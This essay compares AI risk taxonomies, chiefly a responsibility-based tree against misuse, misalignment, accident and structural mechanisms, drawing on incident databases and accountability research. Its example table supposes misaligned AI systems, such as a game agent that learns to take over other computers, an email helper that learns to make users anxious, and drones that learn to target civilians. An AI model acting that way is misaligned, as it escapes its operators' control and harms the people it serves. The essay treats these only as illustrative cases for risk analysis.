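*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists many earlier classifications, including one that divides AI risk into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. These four suit the comparison because only misuse depends on anyone's intent. Misuse means deliberately using AI to do harm. A mistake, also called an accident, happens when a system or its operator fails at a task that everyone wanted done properly. A structural risk comes from how systems, companies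 and people affect one another, and it can arise even if every part works as intended.

The table gives an example for each combination of type and mechanism. Only the flash crash really happened. Some of the other cases are Critch and Russell's stories, and the rest are invented for this comparison.

| Type | Misalignment | Misuse | Accident | Structural risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | Companies in a production web pursue growth at people's expense | Hundreds of unconnected fraudsters destroy trust in online payments | A flaw in free code with hundreds of authors shuts down hospitals | Many firms' trading programs together cause a flash crash |
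| 2. Bigger than expected | A hobbyist's game-playing agent learns to take over other computers | People stir up hatred with insults that leaked from a laboratory | Pension funds adopt a student's free calculator, which has a rounding error | An advice bot becomes popular, and groups of friends quit their jobs together |
| 3. Worse than expected | An email helper learns to make its users anxious | Terrorists design a germ with a model meant for medicine | A diagnostic system misreads scans from a new machine in every hospital | Banks that all follow one sound trading adviser sell at the same moment |
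| 4. Willful indifference | X-corp's system sets users against one another, and managers ignore complaints | A gang attacks hospitals with a model whose makers knew it could do this | A company sells power-grid software that it knows may fail in cold weather | The trading adviser's makers ignore a warning that the banks will all sell at once |
| 5. Criminal weaponization | A gang's hacking agent attacks targets that the gang wanted to spare | Extremists bomb a city with drones | A bug makes a gang's extortion program destroy the records it locked | An extremist group's fake news leads savers and trading programs to empty sound banks |
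| 6. State weaponization | An army's drones learn to treat civilians as targets | A government hunts down a minority with AI | A coding error lets a cyberweapon spread to the country's own allies | An army's drones set off automatic defences in several countries |

Types 5 and 6 always involve some misuse, because the creators mean harm. Their other cells show how the harm could grow beyond what the creators intended. In Types 2 to 4, the people who misuse the system are not its creators, so it matters a lot who counts as the creator.

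Every combination has a plausible example, so knowing the mechanism rarely settles the type, and knowing the type rarely settles the mechanism.

### What the responsibility lens adds

The flash crash doesn't fit well into a scheme limited to misalignment, misuse and accident, because most of the trading programs did what their owners wanted. The tree's first question covers such cases, before anyone has to find a fault.

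This was a bigger advantage in 2023 than it is now, because newer mechanism-based schemes often include a heading for such harm. Chin draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", that small failures in complex, tightly connected systems can combine into a catastrophe nobody foresaw. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides AI risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and describes responsibility for systemic risks as spread across many actors and systems.

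But responsibility can be concentrated even when the mechanism is structural. The advice bot and the flash crash are both structural, but one team made the bot, and a regulator could order that team to change it. Ordering one trading firm to change its behavior would not have made the market safe. Responsibility is diffuse in the case of the fraudsters, even though the mechanism is ordinary misuse.

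The tree also separates an honest mistake from a harm that somebody tolerated. The email helper and X-corp's testing system are in the same column, but only X-corp's managers had ignored complaints. (Type 4 would also include a careful company that expected a risk and worked hard to reduce it, which is a weakness of the tree.)

Grey and Segerie instead call corporate indifference an amplifier, along with accidents, races between developers and failures of coordination, because it makes every kind of risk more likely and more severe. This is sensible for predicting harm, since indifference causes harm only when combined with a dangerous system. It is less useful for deciding how to respond, because it groups indifference with accidents. Better tests may be enough after an honest mistake, but they won't help with a company that ignores the results.

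The type also suggests which institution could act, which is hard to tell from the label "misuse" alone. Among the misuse cases, the police can pursue the extremists who use drones, but they are unlikely to pursue their own government for hunting down a minority. If a company released a model that it knew could attack hospitals, a regulator or court can act against the company as well as the gang. The hate-speech leak is a reason to improve security standards in laboratories. For the unconnected fraudsters, changing the rules of the payment system would probably achieve more than pursuing them one at a time.

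### What an engineer can't learn from the type

The main drawback of sorting by responsibility is that it can put cases with much the same technical fault under different types. Critch and Russell compare two of their fictional cases, X-corp's testing system and the Corrupt Mediator. Each system learned to create needs because its training or testing rewarded use rather than benefit, but the mediator is Type 3 and X-corp is Type 4.

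As with the AI tutor, the same fault could turn up under any of the six types. Suppose investigators recorded 60 cases of it, spread evenly across the types. An engineer who studied only honest mistakes that were worse than expected would see ten cases and miss the other 50. Because all 60 have the same cause, the likely repair for each is similar, which is to stop rewarding mere use and to measure whether people are better off.

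Each type also mixes unrelated faults. The four examples of willful indifference need four different fixes: a new training goal, tighter control over who can use a model, tests in cold weather, and a limit on how many banks follow the same advice. All four companies may need outside pressure, but an engineer who knew only that a case was Type 4 would not know which fix to make.

The tree is even less useful to engineers when an AI system forms harmful aims of its own, because the tree has no category for the AI's intent.

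Chin gives engineers more detail to use, describing each risk along seven dimensions, including whether the harm is intentional, whether it comes from an AI system's competence or its failure, and whether it involves one agent or several. Chin also traces the steps to each harm, so a developer can look for a way to interrupt each step. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with dangerous biological capabilities, the event is the release of a germ, and the consequence is mass injury and death. But Chin's dimension for intent distinguishes only intentional from unintentional harm, so it would put the email helper and X-corp in the same category.

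Slattery and colleagues ran into a similar limit when they built the MIT AI Risk Repository. Categories for how a risk arises didn't fit well with categories for the damage it does, so they gave up on a single classification and made two that people can use together. That seems the right approach here too. An investigator could record both the type and the mechanism and lose little.

### How later researchers have used the tree

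Researchers seem to have cited the tree more often than they have used it to sort cases. Chin lists it among earlier taxonomies, and Grey and Segerie include the production web in an appendix of scenarios. The tree's entry in the MIT repository breaks it into separate parts.

Slattery and colleagues filed the tree's risks under four of their 24 kinds of hazard and harm: cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; competitive dynamics; governance failure; and lack of capability or robustness. Types 5 and 6 clearly fit the first. Under competitive dynamics, the repository cites Critch and Russell on profit-seeking developers who allow harms such as pollution and misinformation, which is their description of Type 4. It cites them on laboratory leaks and addictive products under lack of capability or robustness. That category is an odd fit for addictive products, which may do harm because they work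 well.

The repository doesn't list the tree under multi-agent risks, possibly because the coders put each risk only in the category that seemed most relevant. But unexpected interactions between many AI systems were among the dangers Critch and Russell most wanted to highlight, so someone searching the repository for that danger could miss one of the frameworks that most emphasize it.

### What incident records show

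A classification is more useful if people can apply it to the evidence they have. Much of the public evidence about AI harm comes from databases that volunteers and editors compile from press reports.

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) studied 499 incidents involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video. They combined two public databases and manually selected the incidents in which generative AI was at fault. Two of them practised on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently, and resolved every disagreement through discussion. For each incident they recorded up to two harms, up to two groups of victims, and every failure that contributed, so an incident can appear in more than one row of the table.

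| Where the failure arose | Incidents | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | False statements that the AI presented as fact (56) |
| Design | 112 | Problematic collection or use of data (86) |
| Release | 9 | Use that the developer had failed to anticipate (6) |

Malicious use contributed to about 40% of the incidents, and much of it involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos. Some harms resulted from a combination of failures. For example, AIs invented legal citations, and people submitted them to courts without checking them. Preventing either failure could have prevented the harm.

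Most incidents harmed people who were not using the AI system. Li and colleagues think this weakens an ordinary form of accountability, in which people who choose to use a technology accept some of its risks. Users of generative AI often get the benefits while other people suffer the harm, so developers have less commercial reason to prevent it. Neither the tree nor the four mechanisms include a question about the victims, which looks like an omission.

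An earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving AI of every kind found nearly the reverse. Most incidents harmed the person using the system, and most were not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which is plausible because deepfakes are made for use against other people. But the earlier researchers also used language models to classify the incidents, so some of the difference may come from the method.

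These records are hard to classify with the tree. Press reports often reveal that a user meant harm but seldom what a developer expected. Li and colleagues identified 14 kinds of failure, but none distinguishes a developer that knew of a danger from one that didn't, so someone with only these codes could find many malicious users but could rarely tell Type 3 from Type 4. Sometimes the harm is uncertain too. When a report left it unclear whether anyone had suffered, the coders assumed that harm had occurred. In one case, a chatbot had persuaded its user to have a dog put down, and the coders assumed the decision was wrong.

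### Why slow harms are missing

Both databases define an incident as a single event, and one requires it to be sudden. The flash crash would qualify, but the AI tutor that slowly leaves a generation unable to read a long text might not, because that harm doesn't happen on a particular day. Li and colleagues give the loss of critical thinking as an example of a harm that researchers can measure only over months or years. In the arrest-prediction story, a newspaper might report one unfair rejection and one doubtful arrest, and a database could list both without anybody noticing that they were parts of the same loop.

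Rating the incidents by severity doesn't solve this. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to score reports from the AI Incident Database from negligible to catastrophic in each of 13 categories of harm. MIT warns that the scores don't capture harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

Journalists also prefer surprising or controversial stories, and companies have little reason to publicise failures they find during testing, so these databases probably over-represent deepfakes of celebrities and under-represent faults in training data. A low count of Type 1 harms in them is therefore very weak evidence that such harms are rare. Better evidence would come from surveys, school results and employment figures, which track whole populations over time.

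### Who answers for an AI harm?

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied how people responded to AI harms. They analysed all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025 and 4,743 related reports. For each incident, they recorded who was harmed and whether the developer (who made the system) and the deployer (who put it to use) were known. They then read the 638 reports about the 48 incidents that the database's editors had tagged with at least one response.

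The developer and deployer were both known in 71.5% of incidents and were the same organisation in almost 45%. Neither was known in 9.4% of incidents, and four-fifths of those involved deepfakes. Responses were more common when neither was known than when one organisation held both roles and was the obvious party to question. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 29% of those with a tagged response, three times their share of the database, while incidents with one organisation in both roles made up 33%.

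Richards and colleagues infer that having a known responsible party doesn't make a response more likely. The figures support this less well than they seem to. The editors set out to tag official statements by the responsible companies, but only five of the 163 reports they tagged were official statements. The others were mostly comments obtained by journalists or regulators, or reactions from victims, schools and lawmakers. When nobody knows who made a deepfake, only other people can react, so these incidents were bound to appear to have unusually many responses of that kind.

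The shortage of official responses is a firmer finding, and even the five that were given contained too little technical detail for other developers to learn from. Some companies suggested that someone else was responsible. When an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer's spokesperson said that customers had been able to tailor it. This is an example of the problem of many hands, even though both parties were known.

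The victim's identity may also affect how a company responds. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted offensive messages, but it began an official investigation within a month when another of its systems harmed an organisation. Companies plausibly take more care when victims have lawyers, but two incidents can't establish a pattern.

A case at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, shows that institutions can act without knowing whom to blame. In 2023, the school learned that fake nude images of female students were circulating. The police had trouble investigating because they couldn't obtain the images. Parents organised meetings, the school promised to teach students about the misuse of AI, and a 14-year-old student campaigned for new laws. State lawmakers committed to drafting a law, and two members of Congress reintroduced a federal bill. The victims found people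 who could help before anyone had identified a culprit. The tree starts from the creators, so it would have been of little use to them at that stage.

### Hidden expectations

The incident records support the common-sense objection to the tree that creators can hide or deny what they expected. Researchers often disagree about intent even when describing a risk in general. Slattery and colleagues coded 35% of the MIT repository's entries on AI concentrating power as intentional, 33% as unintentional and 31% as unclear or both.

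The best reply is that courts routinely infer states of mind from documents and behaviour. Mechanisms can be hidden too, since an outsider may need a company's training records to tell whether a system was pursuing the wrong goal or was bad at its job. This reply works for an investigator who can demand documents, but it doesn't help a journalist or a database editor, who would do better to write "Type 3 or 4" than to guess.

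### Blurred groups and races

Sorting is also difficult because a group can be more or less unified. Suppose one company sells 60% of a country's AI tutors and twenty small firms sell the rest. If that makes the company primarily accountable, the type depends on what it expected. If it doesn't, the harm is Type 1, and the tree's remaining questions are skipped.

Defenders of the tree can reply that most useful categories have blurred edges. Competition authorities, for example, have to decide when a company is dominant, and the idea is still useful in clear cases. But an error matters more in the tree because the question about unity comes first, so one debatable judgement could mean that the largest seller is never asked what it knew. It would be safer to ask every large contributor the remaining questions, even when the harm as a whole is Type 1.

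The same rule helps classify a race between AI laboratories. The race as a whole is Type 1 because no single group is primarily accountable for it. But a laboratory that releases a model while expecting a substantial risk is Type 4 when judged alone. Each laboratory would naturally prefer to be judged as part of the race. Researchers are also divided. In the MIT repository, 40% of the entries on competitive dynamics present the risk as intentional and 45% as unintentional.

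Both classifications can be correct, because one covers the pressure to hurry and the other covers a particular release. A treaty might reduce the pressure, and a regulator could block the release. Still, judging each release separately can hide the combined risk. Suppose five laboratories each release a model with an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. Each laboratory might argue that 2% is not substantial and claim to be Type 3, even though almost anyone would call the combined risk substantial. An investigator should therefore also ask what each laboratory expected its rivals to do, and whether its own release would make them hurry.

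### The order of the questions

How a mixed case is classified depends heavily on the order of the tree's questions. The case of the saboteur whose attack on one rival spreads to a country's banks is Type 2, but it could be Type 5 if the question about intent came earlier, as it does in Critch and Tsimerman's omnicide taxonomy.

The question about unity has to come first, because the later questions assume a shared state of mind. But the question about impact doesn't have to come before the one about intent, because people can intend harm without expecting a major impact.

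The simplest fix is to answer all five questions and record the answers alongside the type. The saboteur's record would then include the intention to harm, so a prosecutor could find it even if the case were classified as "bigger than expected". This takes more work, and some answers would be "unknown", but it solves most of the problems caused by the order of the questions.

### Does blame discourage disclosure?

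A company that expects its engineers' reports to become evidence against it may write fewer reports or keep them private. This is perhaps the most serious practical objection to sorting by responsibility, because engineers need those reports to prevent the next failure. The AI Incident Database took its inspiration from aviation, where specialist teams investigate accidents and publish their findings so that the whole industry can learn.

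Companies already disclose so little that blaming them may not reduce disclosure much further. None of the responses that Richards and colleagues examined seemed to have come to the database directly from a developer or deployer. But this evidence is inconclusive, since fear of blame may be one reason companies disclose so little.

A better reply is to investigate causes separately from blame. Safety investigators could collect technical accounts in confidence and publish how the failure happened without naming the company. Courts and regulators could use their own powers to establish what people had known. Li and colleagues mention that the research organisation MITRE is developing a confidential repository of incidents. Companies would probably report things to it they would never tell a newspaper.

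The separation can't be complete, because a test report that helps an engineer understand a fault may also prove that the company knew about it. If giving the report to safety investigators made it confidential everywhere, a company could use that to hide evidence of willful indifference. A fairer rule would protect what a company tells the investigators but not the original documents, which a court could still demand. Some companies would then write less down, but a legal duty to test and keep records would limit that. The records would also give engineers something to learn from even when nobody was to blame.
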